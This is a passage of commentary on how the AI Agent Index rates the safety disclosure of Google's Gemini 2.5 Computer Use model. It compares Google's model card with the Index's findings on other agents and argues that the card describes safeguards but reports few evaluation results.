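To qualify for the AI Agent Index, an agent has to work off the shelf for people who can't program. The Computer Use model doesn't qualify because developers must build a loop around it, so it appears instead within the Index's entry for Google's chat app, *Gemini*. The model card supports only one field in that entry, on guardrails, which mentions the training to recognise high-stakes actions and the system that monitors and filters what the model does. The entry's fields on the risks Google evaluated and the results cover Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, and include content policies, dangerous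 weapons, cyber attacks, autonomy and deceptive alignment. The entry lists no result for clicking, buying or resisting a malicious page.

So the credit seems to rest on the agent having a model card and on the card's description of safeguards. The card describes Google's red teaming and other evaluations but doesn't report what they found, so it discloses them only in a loose sense.

The Index is also inconsistent about how many systems have their own cards. It gives four in one passage and two in a case study, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The Gemini entry rates the chat app at the two lowest of five levels of autonomy, so the app can hardly be one of the 13 most autonomous agents. Staufer and colleagues probably added the Computer Use model to that count separately.

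Even so, the favourable comparison is fair. The Index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents, and it found no public information for 135 of the 240. It found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no documented guardrails for nine. It also found no agent-specific safety evaluation for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, although Comet acts with more independence than almost any other agent in the Index. Google named the risks of its agent on launch day and described specific measures against them, which most developers hadn't done.

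An index of this kind doesn't separate good descriptions from measurements. The average completed field is 14 words long, and "safety monitoring and filtering" fills a field as well as a result from a test on 607 tasks would. Google's card fell well short of the OpenAI and Anthropic cards. It also fell short of its own introduction, where Google DeepMind wrote that model cards are meant to provide essential information on "safety performance".
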